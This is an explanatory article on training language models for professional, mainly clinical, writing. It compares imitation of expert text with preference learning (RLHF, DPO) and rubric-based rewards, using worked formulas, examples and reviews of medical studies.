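# Training language models on expert preferences and rewards, and how this compares with imitating expert text

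## Expert practice and the ways a model can be trained towards it

A large language model is a program that continues text. Developers first train it on a very large body of writing, from which it learns grammar, facts and a range of styles, and then adjust it for particular work. For professional work, such as drafting a hospital letter, reviewing a contract or marking an essay, they want the output to resemble what a competent professional would produce. One method is to train the model to reproduce texts that experts wrote. The other is to let the model write, give each attempt a score that represents expert judgement, and change the model so that high-scoring attempts become more likely. Most of the published evidence on both methods comes from medicine, with less from law, finance and teaching.

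### How a language model writes, and what imitation changes

A model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given everything so far, it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. The software picks one and appends it, and the model computes fresh probabilities for the next position. The probability of a whole response is therefore the product of the probabilities of its tokens. With x for the prompt, y for the response and θ for the model's adjustable parameters:

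$$\pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \pi_\theta(y_1 \mid x) \cdot \pi_\theta(y_2 \mid x, y_1) \cdots \pi_\theta(y_T \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{T-1})$$

This distribution over responses is the model's *policy*, a term from reinforcement learning for the rule by which an agent picks an action in a given situation. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) gives the example of a thermostat, for which one possible policy is to switch the heater on whenever the room is below 70°F. For a language model, the situation is the prompt and the action is the response. The same prompt can yield many different letters, and training changes how often the model writes each kind.

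After pretraining, a model often has the knowledge needed to answer a question but not the desired behaviour. Lambert prompted Llama 3.1 405B with "The president of the united states in 2006 was". It named George W. Bush, then continued with governors, senators and fragments of web pages. Tülu 3 405B, which had been trained further, answered in two sentences.

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT), or imitation, is the simplest kind of further training. It needs prompts and, for each prompt, a *reference text*: a text that an expert wrote or approved. *Fine-Tuning Small Reasoning Models for Quantum Field Theory* (2026) gives the quantity to minimise when the reference text y* is an expert's solution to a problem; each token's probability depends on the prompt and on the reference tokens that come before it:

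$$\mathcal{L}_{SFT} = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log \pi_\theta(y_t^* \mid x, y_{<t}^*)$$

Suppose a reference letter contains "troponin was normal", and the model gives those three tokens probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.8. The negative natural logarithms are 0.69, 1.39 and 0.22, which add up to a loss of 2.30. If training raises the middle probability to 0.5, the loss falls to 1.61. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) consists of repeating this over thousands of letters. It uses the same loss as the first, much larger round of training, as *Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE* (2025) points out, so SFT is more of the same training on better-chosen text.

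The formula contains only the probability of the token that the expert wrote. If the model gives "normal" a probability of 0.6, the loss at that position is 0.51, whether the other 0.4 is on "unremarkable" (harmless) or on "raised" (the opposite finding). The formula also doesn't measure whether the expert's letter was good. Whoever chose the reference texts had to judge that beforehand, and may not have done so.

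### Reward, on-policy sampling and KL divergence

A *reward* is a single number that measures how desirable an action is. In Lambert's thermostat example, the reward is 1 when the room is within two degrees of its target and 0 otherwise. In language-model training, the reward is usually given for a complete response, so a letter might get 0.7 out of 1. Lambert contrasts this with SFT, which trains the model to reproduce one particular text token by token. With rewards, the model learns which responses are better and which to avoid.

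The model itself generates the responses that earn these scores. Learning is *on-policy* when the current policy generated the text it learns from, whereas SFT uses a fixed dataset. *Proximal Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) shows that SFT is a special case of policy gradients, a common family of reinforcement-learning methods. These methods weight each sampled token by its *advantage*, meaning how much better that token is than the average choice at that point. In SFT, the tokens come from the stored dataset and the weight is always 1, so training reinforces everything the expert wrote equally and never gives a token a negative weight.

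On-policy learning has an obvious weakness: it can only reinforce what the model already does now and then. If one letter in twenty from the current model is good, a batch of eight letters has about a 34% chance of containing a good one. If the figure is one in a million, the trainer will wait a very long time, while SFT can put the expert's version in front of the model on the first day. Jin, Luan and colleagues (2025), in *RL Fine-Tuning Heals OOD Forgetting in SFT*, make the same point about reasoning tasks, where a model with too little prior knowledge earns no positive reward to learn from. (Usage is a little loose here. Lambert notes that people who work with preference data also call text on-policy when it came from a slightly earlier version of the same model.)

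The third idea is a leash. The model starts out fluent and broadly competent, and a trainer chasing a score does not want to lose that. *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, or KL divergence, measures how far one probability distribution lies from another. For a single token position, *Entropy-KL Divergence-based Token Masking* (2026) defines it as a sum over the vocabulary V:

$$KL(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{ref}) = \sum_{v \in V} \pi_\theta(v) \log \frac{\pi_\theta(v)}{\pi_{ref}(v)}$$

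Here π_ref is a frozen copy of the model, usually from the start of reward training. Say that copy, midway through a letter, is evenly split between "admitted" and "discharged". If the trained model is also split evenly, the divergence is 0. At 80 to 20 it is 0.19, and at 99 to 1 it is 0.64. The usual training objective subtracts a multiple of this from the reward:

$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}\left[r(x,y)\right] - \beta \, KL(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{ref})$$

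With β set to 0.1, shifting from an even split to 80–20 improves the training objective only if it raises the expected reward by more than 0.019. A larger β keeps the model closer to where it started.

Developers usually combine imitation and reward. According to Lambert, OpenAI's InstructGPT, which set the pattern around the launch of ChatGPT, was trained with supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on roughly 10,000 examples, then a reward model was fitted to comparisons on 33,000 prompts, and reinforcement learning followed on 31,000 prompts. Tülu 3, a later model whose training is openly documented, used about a million SFT examples, about a million preference pairs and only some 10,000 prompts for a last round of reinforcement learning. For several 2026 models, developers trained separate specialists, each with its own SFT and reinforcement learning, then merged their skills into one model. Anyone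 training a model for a professional task therefore usually has to decide what to add after SFT, and that depends on what they think the expertise consists of.

### Four things "expert practice" can mean

In a hypothetical case, a 58-year-old woman arrives at an emergency department. She has had pressure across her chest for two hours. The clinician takes a history and examines her. Her electrocardiogram (ECG), a tracing of the heart's electrical activity, looks normal. A blood test finds troponin, a protein that damaged heart muscle releases, just above the lowest level the laboratory can detect. A validated risk tool puts her at low risk of a heart attack. The clinician decides what to do next and, at the end of the visit, writes to her family doctor.

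The clinician's letter is the most tangible piece of expertise here. With the history and test results as the prompt, it can serve as the reference text for the supervised fine-tuning (SFT) loss. *Fine Tuning Large Language Models for Medicine* (Savage, Ma and colleagues, 2024) describes SFT as training a model to mimic gold-standard responses. The letter reflects the profession's vocabulary, order of presentation and sense of how much to say, but it contains almost nothing about the options the clinician turned down.

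An expert's choice between two options gives the model training data on the rejected option as well as the preferred one. Suppose a clinician is shown two plans, one that repeats the troponin test before deciding and one that sends the patient home because the ECG was normal. If she picks the first, her choice creates a preference pair, which consists of a prompt, two responses and a label marking which is better. She doesn't have to write anything. In the study by Savage and colleagues, a physician sorted patient messages by urgency and by who should answer them; his answer became the preferred response and the wrong answer became the rejected one. Preference labels do not always reflect an expert's choice, however. In the same study's summarisation task, GPT-4 wrote the "gold standard" summaries and a Llama 2 model wrote the rejected ones, so the pairs recorded a preference for one model's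 text over another's, with no clinician choosing between them.

Professions also write down what they expect of their members, and these *standards* supply criteria that a person or a program can score. NICE's *Recent-onset chest pain of suspected cardiac origin* (2010), the guideline from the body that advises the health service in England, tells clinicians not to rule out an acute coronary syndrome (a heart attack or a closely related condition) just because a resting ECG is normal. It also calls for a second troponin test in low-risk patients whose first is positive. Either rule converts easily into a yes-or-no question about the plan. A summary of the American guideline in *American Family Physician*, *Chest Pain Evaluation* (2023), asks for an ECG within ten minutes of arrival, which can be checked from timestamps. Some standards cover single words. The American Heart Association's *Top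 Things to Know* (2021) discourages describing chest pain as "atypical" because the word is misleading. If a hospital's doctors used the word before 2021, a model trained on their letters from that period will learn to use it, while the same letters would score lower on a criterion drawn from the guideline.

Good practice also involves more than meeting standards. NICE states that its recommendations are not mandatory and do not override the clinician's responsibility to decide for the individual patient. Every criterion in a list can be correct, and the list can still omit the reason a particular patient needed something else.

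The remaining part of expert practice is the *procedure*, the order of work that led to the decision. NICE asks for the ECG and the blood sample on arrival, and for a detailed history that covers the pain, other symptoms, earlier heart disease, risk factors and previous investigations. The procedure has branches, since the clinician can skip the detailed history if the ECG already confirms a major heart attack. The clinician then has to interpret the troponin result using the time since the pain began and the probability of a heart attack before the test. Two clinicians can reach the same decision and write the same letter even if one followed this procedure and the other was lucky. Scoring only the final result would give both the same reward, but scoring the steps (a process reward) can distinguish them if somebody recorded the steps.

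### A hard case: the copied letter

Suppose the letter is partly boilerplate. It lists the patient's ears, nose and throat as normal, and it includes a line about imaging that someone copied from an older note. A qualified clinician signed the letter, so by authorship it is expert text, and SFT would train a model to reproduce it, including the boilerplate.

The habit is common, at least in the hospital notes that such a letter may draw on. Steinkamp, Kantrowitz and Airan-Javia (2022), in *Prevalence and Sources of Duplicate Information in the Electronic Medical Record*, searched 104 million notes from one American health system for runs of ten words that had already appeared in the same patient's record, and found that 50.1% of all words were duplicates by this measure. Grattan, Florig and colleagues (2026), in *The Growing Use of Copy-Paste and Its Impact on Creation and Propagation*, followed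 trainee doctors' notes in one intensive care unit and found that the copied share rose from 42% in 2017 to 56% in 2022. A reviewer then compared the copied passages in 173 notes with laboratory values, drug records and radiology reports, and found at least one error in the copied text of 86% of the notes, with an average of about three per note. One contained the phrase "No new imaging", copied from two days earlier, although the patient had had two X-rays in the past day.

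A single reviewer made those judgements, and most of the errors were omissions, which typed text might also have contained. Only out-of-date statements became more frequent as the copied share went up, but these are the errors one would expect from copying.

The most telling evidence for the chest-pain letter comes from *Concordance Between Electronic Clinical Documentation and Physicians’ Observed Behavior* (Berdahl, Moran and colleagues, 2019). Observers followed nine trainee emergency physicians through 180 patient visits and compared what they did with what they recorded. The observers could confirm 53.2% of the body-system examinations that the notes described in checkable terms. Among patients with chest pain or breathlessness, they saw nothing to support 22 of 26 recorded ear, nose and throat examinations, compared with 4 of 38 heart and lung examinations. The study is small, and three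 further physicians withdrew their data after learning its real purpose. But it makes sense that the doctors mostly did the heart and lung examinations, which mattered for these patients, and that the padding was in the ear, nose and throat findings. An SFT loss counts the tokens from the padding as well as those from the examinations that were done.

Corby, Ash and colleagues (2025) interviewed 22 clinicians and students for *Copy Tools in the Electronic Health Record*, at the same university as the intensive-care study. All of them said that copying can put errors into notes, and some described distress at doing it, yet they valued the tools, which one called "a survival mechanism". The interviewees were volunteers from a single institution, so the proportions mean little. The interviews do show that a professional can routinely write something without regarding it as good work. An expert's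 signature is therefore some evidence of expert practice, but rather weak evidence for copied passages.

Copied text in a medical record can be useful. Steinkamp and colleagues argue that duplication is a rational response to record systems that require a new document at every encounter, because copying is the main way to keep a still-relevant fact in view. For example, a past heart attack belongs in this week's letter in much the same words as last week's. Experts want each statement to be true of the patient today, and a criterion that penalised repetition would remove the useful copies along with the outdated ones.

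The other signals can convey that wish, within limits. An expert comparing two letters will prefer the one without the outdated line about imaging if she has the radiology report, but without the report she may well prefer the letter that looks more thorough. A criterion that every finding must match the record would also catch the imaging error, but it would miss the ear, nose and throat examination that never took place, because the record says it did. Berdahl and colleagues found this discrepancy between the record and the visit only by putting observers and audio recorders in the room.

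## Learning from experts' preferences between outputs

A *preference* is a judgement that one response to a prompt is better than another, such as a clinician's choice between two draft letters. Developers train on preferences in two main ways. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), they fit a reward model to the preferences and then train the language model to score well on it. In direct preference optimisation (DPO), they skip the reward model and train the language model on the pairs. The two methods share most of their mathematics, and both can be run on labels of any quality. In most of the medical studies below, no expert chose between the responses.

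### What a comparison records

A *rating* gives a single response a number on a fixed scale. For *MedGUIDE* (2025), a test of clinical decision-making, six experts rated 500 multiple-choice questions from 1 to 5 on five criteria, and the researchers trained a reward model on those ratings to score the other 15,500. Ratings show how much better one response is than another, but raters use the scale differently, and *ProMedical* (2026) lists the resulting variation between raters as the main defect of ratings. If one doctor rates every response a point higher than her colleague does, their ratings differ even though they prefer the same responses. *ProMedical* also describes a drawback of preferences, which is that the label doesn't show how much better the preferred response was, or whether it was preferred for its safety or its helpfulness.

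An *edit* is an expert's change to a draft. It provides a preference pair without extra work, since the edited version is preferred to the draft, and it shows where the fault was. A *reference text* comes without a worse version, so somebody has to find or make one to form a pair, as researchers do in much of the medical literature.

### From comparisons to a reward model

Choices are wins and losses, while training needs numbers. The usual bridge is the Bradley–Terry model, named after two statisticians who published it in 1952. It assumes that every response has a hidden score r, and that the chance of an expert preferring one response depends only on the difference between the scores. With y_w for the preferred ("winning") response and y_l for the rejected one:

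$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

When two outputs have equal scores, the predicted chance that an expert prefers either one is 50%. If one output leads by 1 point, the chance that the expert prefers it is 73%, and a lead of 3 points raises this to 95%. Adding ten to every score for a prompt leaves these predictions unchanged because they depend only on the difference between scores, so a reward of 4 means little on its own.

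The reward model that supplies the scores is usually a second language model, adapted to output one number for a whole response. Developers adjust its parameters φ until the recorded choices look probable. Bhujel (2026), in *PrivMedChat*, a study of privacy in medical chatbots, gives the standard loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{RM}(\phi) = -\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y_w) - r_\phi(x,y_l)\big)\right]$$

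The loss is 0.31 if the reward model scores the preferred letter 1 point above the rejected one, and 1.31 if it scores it 1 point below. After training on thousands of pairs, the reward model can score letters that nobody compared. In the last stage of RLHF, the policy writes letters, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm (most often proximal policy optimisation, or PPO) makes the high-scoring ones more likely. The KL penalty keeps the policy close to its reference copy, partly because optimising too hard for an imperfect reward model's scores makes the letters worse.

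### The policy that the objective favours

For a single prompt, the KL-regularised objective adds up, over all possible responses, the reward minus the penalty:

$$J(\pi) = \sum_y \pi(y \mid x)\left[r(x,y) - \beta \log\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{ref}(y \mid x)}\right]$$

One can solve this exactly. Since r equals β log exp(r/β), the reward fits inside the logarithm:

$$J(\pi) = -\beta \sum_y \pi(y \mid x) \log\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{ref}(y \mid x)\exp\left(r(x,y)/\beta\right)}$$

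The denominator would be a probability distribution if it added up to 1. Let Z(x) be its actual sum over all responses, and divide by it to define

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{ref}(y \mid x)\exp\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right)$$

The objective then becomes

$$J(\pi) = \beta \log Z(x) - \beta\, KL(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)$$

Z(x) does not depend on the policy, so the best policy is the one that minimizes the KL divergence. A KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are identical, so the best policy is π*. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) also gives this solution. It multiplies each response's original probability by a factor that grows exponentially with the response's reward.

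For the patient with chest pain, suppose the reference model writes a padded letter with probability 0.8 and an accurate one with probability 0.2, and the reward model scores them 0 and 1. With β = 0.5, the accurate letter's weight becomes 0.2 × e² ≈ 1.48 and the padded letter's stays at 0.8, so the accurate letter's probability rises to 1.48/2.28, or about 65%. With β = 0.1, the factor is e¹⁰, about 22,000, and the probability rises above 99.9%. This difference comes entirely from the developer's choice of β, since the experts' preference is the same in both cases. If the reference model gave the accurate letter zero probability, that probability would stay at zero however large the reward.

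### Direct preference optimisation

For real letters nobody can compute Z(x), because it is a sum over every possible text. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues found a way round this in *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023). They turned the solution around, so that it expresses the reward in terms of the policy:

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log\frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{ref}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

The Bradley–Terry model needs only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, and in that difference the Z(x) terms cancel. Now put the trainable policy π_θ in place of π*, and let h stand for the *log-ratio* of a response, which measures how much more likely the policy is to write it than the reference copy is:

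$$h_\theta(y) = \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{ref}(y \mid x)$$

The DPO loss is the negative logarithm of the probability of the expert's choice:

$$\mathcal{L}_{DPO}(\theta) = -\mathbb{E}\Big[\log\sigma\big(\beta\,[h_\theta(y_w) - h_\theta(y_l)]\big)\Big]$$

Suppose β is 0.1 and, partway through training, the log-ratio is +2 for the preferred letter and −3 for the rejected one. The model is then about 7.4 times as likely as the reference copy to write the preferred letter, and a twentieth as likely to write the rejected one. The margin is 0.1 × (2 − (−3)) = 0.5, so the implied probability of the expert's choice is σ(0.5) ≈ 0.62. The loss is about 0.47, down from 0.69 at the start of training, when both log-ratios were 0. The next update raises the probability of the preferred letter and lowers that of the rejected one, with a strength proportional to 1 − 0.62 = 0.38. For a pair that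 the model misranked by the same margin, this factor would be 0.62, so DPO gives more weight to pairs that the model still gets wrong.

The loss depends only on the difference between the log-ratios, so it can fall even when the preferred letter becomes less likely. Log-ratios of −1 and −6 also give a margin of 0.5 and a loss of 0.47, but the model now writes the preferred letter about a third as often as before. The lost probability has gone to letters outside the pair, which no expert has looked at. The preferred letter is most likely to lose probability when the two letters share much of their wording, because an update that makes the rejected letter less likely also affects the shared phrases. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), by contrast, the loss on a reference text can fall only if that text becomes more likely.

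DPO is popular because it is simple. *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) describes its training as much like supervised learning, with no reward model to fit. Rafailov and colleagues reported results similar to or better than those of RLHF with almost no tuning, but they left open how a DPO model behaves on unfamiliar prompts, compared with one trained on an explicit reward. This is a reasonable concern because the reward model in RLHF scores new text from the current policy, whereas standard DPO uses a fixed set of pairs and gets no signal about other text the model has started to write.

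### Where the pairs come from

The most direct way to learn experts' preferences is to have them compare outputs, but few published examples exist. *MentalHospital* (2026), which simulates psychiatric consultations, trained a model to grade clinical work. When the grader was unsure, a clinician read five candidate ratings, each with a rationale, and picked the one that best matched the quality of the work. Her choice became the preferred response in a DPO pair. Her preferences therefore trained the grader, not a model that conducts consultations.

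Edits are far more plentiful. Many clinics now use software that listens to a consultation and drafts the note, which the clinician corrects and signs. Jeong, Byun and colleagues (2026), in *Actionable Feedback*, analysed 30,000 such encounters in more than 50 specialties. Most of the team work or interned at Abridge, which makes such software. They estimate that over 45% of the edited notes contain at least one edit that nothing in the model's input supports. For example, the clinician may have added a laboratory result that she saw on another screen. Her edit is correct, but training a model to produce it from the conversation alone teaches the model to make up plausible laboratory results. The paper also separates personal edits, such as switching to bullet points out of preference, from changes that clinicians in general would make.

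Because real edits are confidential, Jeong and colleagues tested the danger on edits generated by a model. Small models drafted summaries of 5,821 hospital stays from MIMIC-III, a public database of intensive-care records, and GPT-5.5 edited each draft to bring it closer to the clinician's original summary. Nurse practitioners checked 25 of the edits and found them all reasonable. Fine-tuning on the raw edited summaries brought the output closer to the clinicians' summaries but also increased unsupported content. Removing the unsupported and personal edits first kept much of the improvement and avoided most of that increase. Jeong and colleagues trained by imitation, but if an edit adds an unsupported sentence, a DPO pair made from it would also include that sentence in the preferred output.

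Some expert edits are correct only for the hospital where they were made. In *Editing with AI*, Sharma, Ramjee and colleagues (2025) had nine ophthalmologists answer 144 questions about cataract surgery, partly from scratch and partly by correcting a model's drafts. One of the main kinds of edit adapted a generic answer to local practice and local patients' expectations. A model trained on one hospital's edits could therefore give another hospital's patients the wrong instructions. The researchers also saw automation bias, the tendency to accept what a machine has written, so a doctor's leaving a sentence unchanged is only weak evidence that she approved of it.

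Where experts are too expensive, developers rank outputs by an automatic measure of similarity to an expert's text, or have another language model judge them. *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention* (2026) used a language model to label 2,400 candidate answers, built preference pairs from the labels, and then repeated the labelling with three other models. The four judges agreed on whether an answer was faithful to its sources 84.3% of the time, but chance alone would have produced 74.7% agreement. Fleiss' kappa, which puts chance at 0 and perfect agreement at 1, was only 0.379. Still, 91.7% of the pairs kept their direction under the other judges' labels, and 1.2% reversed. A ranking can stay the same when judges disagree on one criterion if the two answers also differ on another. These figures measure agreement among language models, though, and a lawyer might rank the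 answers differently.

The cheapest method is to construct the rejected text. In *Clinical Reading Comprehension with Encoder-Decoder Models Enhanced by Direct Preference Optimization*, Al Nahian and Kavuluru (2024) worked with questions whose answer is a phrase in a radiology report. They paired the correct phrase with either their own model's mistakes or a wrong phrase picked by a simple rule, and DPO added 1 to 3 points to a word-overlap score. These labels are hard to dispute because each question has an answer key, which open-ended writing lacks. *How Much Would a Clinician Edit This Draft?* (2026) started with draft replies to patients' messages and used a language model to add content on a given theme for the preferred version and remove it for the rejected one.

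In *Empathy by Design*, Umucu, Solis and colleagues (2025) had one language model write both the preferred and the rejected answer to questions from carers of people with dementia. Their prompt asked for a rejected answer that was rude, technical, willing to prescribe and 200 tokens long, and a preferred answer that was friendly, simple, unwilling to prescribe and 100 tokens long. Because these four properties always change together, the pairs can't show which of them matters, and a model could lower the loss a good deal just by writing less. Training also has no natural stopping point when one kind of text always wins, because the DPO loss keeps falling as the margin between preferred and rejected answers grows. At least one measured effect was modest, with the reading level of the Llama model's answers falling from about grade 12.7 to grade 12.0.

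### Nursing notes and a very small medical model

Fan, Sun and colleagues (2025) used DPO to train Mistral-7B, a small model, to rewrite informal nursing notes about heart-failure patients in intensive care as clear, professional ones. They built 21,210 preference pairs from three kinds of text, ranking GPT rewrites first, Mistral-7B's rewrites second and the nurses' original notes last. The model's BLEU score, which measures word sequences shared with the GPT texts, rose from 0.173 to 0.318, as one would expect after training towards those texts. The ratings by clinical experts are more informative, and for accuracy they rose from 65.2 to 79.6 on a 100-point scale.

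The same experts gave 98.0 for accuracy to 100 careful notes that experienced clinicians had written for the study, and 94.1 to the GPT texts, which the training pairs treated as the ideal. This doesn't show that the ranking was wrong, because the clinicians' notes were not the hurried ones in the database. It is also unclear how much expertise went into the pairs. Fan and colleagues describe the GPT texts as expert-verified, but list the lack of expert validation of the pairs among the study's limitations.

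In their sample output, the original note recorded that staff had reduced the patient's oxygen to 50% and the ventilator's inspiratory pressure to 22. In the DPO model's version, the oxygen came down from 60% and the pressure from 12 to 7.5. The original contains neither starting value, and 7.5 belongs to a different ventilator setting. Because the DPO version reads smoothly, a judge who compared the two notes for clarity without checking the numbers could easily prefer it.

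A study of a much smaller model found another gap between preference and competence. In *MedLLM*, Rahman, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) trained a medical model with 0.1 billion parameters, about a seventieth of the usual size for open medical models. After SFT on exam questions, they ran DPO, pairing the right answer with each wrong one. The average gap in log-probability between right and wrong answers grew from 0.10 to 0.54, which means a right answer was typically 1.1 times as likely as a wrong one before DPO and 1.7 times as likely after. But average accuracy on four benchmarks rose only from 37.0% to 38.4%.

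Accuracy improves only when the right answer moves into first place. The margin also grows on questions that the model already answers correctly, and on those where the right answer becomes more competitive but still isn't the model's top choice. Rahman and colleagues conclude that DPO sharpened distinctions the model could already make and added little new knowledge, which fits the rule that π* only reweights what the reference model would write. However, the training was fairly light. On one exam, the validation loss ended at 0.661, not far below its value of 0.693 before DPO, so a longer run might have changed the accuracy more.

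### When the doctor's own reply is the rejected one

*Balancing Knowledge Delivery and Emotional Comfort in Healthcare Conversational Systems* (Tsai and Chen, 2025) used real exchanges from a website where doctors answer patients' questions. Doctors there tend to reply briefly and without much warmth. Tsai and Chen had GPT-4o mini rewrite some 50,000 exchanges so that the patient sounded frightened, embarrassed or distrustful and the doctor's reply was more soothing. They instructed the model to keep the medical information. For DPO, they used the rewritten reply as the preferred response and the doctor's original as the rejected one.

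In such pairs, the medical content began with a doctor, the wording came from GPT-4o mini, and the judgement that the new version was better came from two computer scientists. There is a decent case for that judgement. A terse reply on a busy website may reflect the doctor's pay and available time more than what the doctor would defend as good work, much as a copied passage in a hospital note does, and a frightened patient does need reassurance. But no clinician compared the two replies, so a model trained on these pairs learns the researchers' view of what a good doctor would have written.

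Bhujel made the opposite choice with similar material. He used doctors' replies from online dialogues as the preferred texts and had a language model, told to answer as a non-expert, write the rejected ones. The other study used the same preference mathematics to train its model away from the doctors' text. A blind comparison by practising doctors, even on a few hundred pairs, would have provided some evidence for one choice or the other.

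The results also suggest a drawback of DPO, which scored higher than SFT on emotional tone but lower on word overlap with the reference texts. Tsai and Chen used an automatic scorer for emotional tone, which gave the original one-billion-parameter Llama model an average of 0.54. SFT on the rewrites raised this to 0.64 and DPO to 0.67, although simply prompting the untrained model for emotional replies also reached 0.64. On single-word overlap with the doctors' own replies, DPO scored 23.8 and SFT 27.3. DPO was further behind on overlap with the soothing rewrites, at 37.7 against 44.5, even though those were its preferred texts. This could happen if DPO had widened the margin without making the preferred texts especially likely. Tsai and Chen did not report the probabilities, and they suggest another cause, which is that both texts in each pair already contained the medical knowledge.

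One test question came from a patient terrified of HIV after a condom broke, who had tested negative several times over the previous three months. The DPO model told the patient "I'm proud of you" and offered to prescribe antiretroviral drugs to reduce the risk. Preventive treatment has to start within about three days of exposure, so the drugs would have come too late to help, and a chatbot cannot prescribe them. The SFT model's reply included the nonsensical claim that not everyone with HIV will develop HIV, but it recommended a test and prescribed nothing. A single example proves little about either method, but the study used only language models and word-overlap scores to evaluate replies, and overlap scores give no extra penalty for dangerous sentences.

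### When experts disagree

Preferences collected from several experts don't represent the views of a single expert, because experts disagree. For *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?* (2026), eight physicians reviewed 50 clinical cases and marked whether each possible choice promoted a given value, violated it or was neutral. Two physicians gave the same mark 59.0% of the time. In 83% of the disagreements, one of them had chosen "neutral", so they mostly disagreed about whether a choice affected the value at all, and less often about whether it promoted or violated it.

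Physicians agree more about errors than about preferences. For *MedPRMBench* (2026), pairs of physicians independently checked 5,763 steps of medical reasoning and agreed 84.71% of the time on whether a step was wrong. Some of the difference comes from the set-up, because two options produce more chance agreement than three, and both physicians saw the same machine-proposed labels. But doctors plausibly also agree more often about what is false than about what matters most, and a preference between two acceptable letters usually depends on what matters most.

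When experts disagree, researchers commonly settle the label by vote. Three general practitioners labelled the data for *Med-RewardBench* (2025), and the majority decided wherever they were uncertain. The final label doesn't record whether the doctors all agreed on a pair of outputs or split two to one.

Keeping every individual vote helps, but training can still lose information about how experts disagree. Suppose 60% of clinicians prefer a short letter and 40% a detailed one. The Bradley–Terry model fits this with a reward difference of log(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. The fit is the same whether every clinician leans slightly towards the short letter or there are two camps, each certain of its view and right about its own patients. The KL-regularised optimum can then magnify the majority preference. If the reference model writes both letters equally often, β = 1 reproduces the 60–40 split,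 while β = 0.1 gives the short letter 98% of the time.

With three or more responses, giving each a single score can fail to represent a group's preferences. Suppose one clinician ranks three letters A, B, C, another ranks them B, C, A, and a third ranks them C, A, B. Two of the three clinicians then prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. No set of scores can reproduce this cycle. The best Bradley–Terry fit gives all three letters the same reward, as it would if the clinicians had no preferences.

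Some of this loss is avoidable, because some disagreements have a cause that a developer can write down. If two hospitals have different follow-up rules, the developer can put the relevant hospital's rule in each prompt, and the two sets of preferences stop conflicting. The local edits that Sharma and colleagues observed and the personal edits in the scribing data seem suited to the same approach. It is harder to apply when clinicians disagree about how to weigh a patient's comfort against a small medical risk, since they may choose differently even when given the same facts.

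## Scoring outputs against criteria that experts wrote

A preference shows a developer which of two letters an expert would rather send, but not why. Experts can give their reasons in advance by writing a *rubric*, a list of criteria for judging a response to one prompt, each weighted by how much it matters. A judge, which in training is usually another language model, marks which criteria the response meets, and the weighted total becomes the reward.

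A rubric can score a letter on its own, so a developer can apply it to new letters without first fitting a reward model to thousands of comparisons. It also allows for many good answers, since two good letters about the same patient may share hardly a sentence. In mathematics and programming, a program can compare a result with the one correct answer or run a test. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, treat the check against a correct answer as the simplest rubric, with a single criterion that the response either meets or doesn't.

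### Two letters about the same patient

The woman with chest pain had a first troponin result that was barely detectable. A rubric for the letter to her family doctor could have four criteria, and two drafts might score as follows.

| Criterion | Weight | Letter A | Letter B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arranges a second troponin test | +5 | yes | yes |
| Doesn't treat the normal ECG as ruling out a heart attack | +3 | yes | yes |
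| Tells the family doctor what to follow up | +2 | no | yes |
| Reports a finding that nobody made | −4 | no | yes |

Letter B mentions a clear chest X-ray, and the patient never had one. Let w_j be the weight of criterion j, and let c_j be 1 if the answer in the table is "yes" and 0 if it is "no". The points come to 5 + 3 = 8 for letter A and 5 + 3 + 2 − 4 = 6 for letter B. The best possible total is the sum of the positive weights, W₊ = 10, and the worst is the sum of the negative ones, W₋ = −4. The reward rescales the total so that the worst letter gets 0 and the best gets 1:

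$$r(x,y) = \frac{\sum_j w_j c_j(x,y) - W_-}{W_+ - W_-}$$

Letter A scores 12/14, or 0.86, and letter B scores 10/14, or 0.71. *WHBench* (2026), which tests models on women's health, calculates scores the same way, with 23 criteria and totals between −58 and +92. Gunjal and colleagues instead reword each penalty as something a good response does, such as avoiding misinformation, give it a positive weight, and divide the points earned by the points available. If "invents nothing" is worth 4 points, letter A again scores 12/14.

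Another version divides the total by the positive points only and raises any negative result to 0. It gives the two letters 0.8 and 0.6. Ye, Yue and colleagues (2025) trained with this version in *Self-Rewarding Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning for Open-Ended Reasoning*. The two versions treat bad letters differently. Suppose two more drafts both invent the X-ray, but one handles the ECG correctly and the other gets nothing right. Their totals are −1 and −4. The second version gives both 0, so the model learns nothing from the better one. The first version gives them 0.21 and 0.

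The ranking of letters A and B depends on the size of the penalty. Letter B gains 2 points for the follow-up advice and loses 4 for the X-ray, so any penalty below 2 would put it ahead. Whoever sets the weights has to make a clinical judgement about how many useful sentences make up for one invented finding. *WHBench* deducts 5 points for failing the main safety criterion and 1 for poor formatting.

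### From scores to updates

Most researchers who train on rubrics use group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). For each prompt, the current policy writes a group of G responses, and the judge scores every one. The trainer then standardises the scores within the group:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

A_i is the advantage of response i. PPO, the older algorithm, needs a second network to estimate how well the policy usually does on a prompt. GRPO uses the group's average reward instead.

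Suppose the group consists of letters A and B, a letter C that only arranges the second troponin test, and a letter D that arranges the test and invents the X-ray. Their scores are 12/14, 10/14, 9/14 and 5/14. The points have a mean of 9 and a standard deviation of 2.55, so the advantages are +1.18, +0.39, 0 and −1.57. Dividing the points by 10 instead of 14 would give the same advantages, because standardising removes the scale. The choice between the two formulas therefore affects GRPO only when a total falls below 0.

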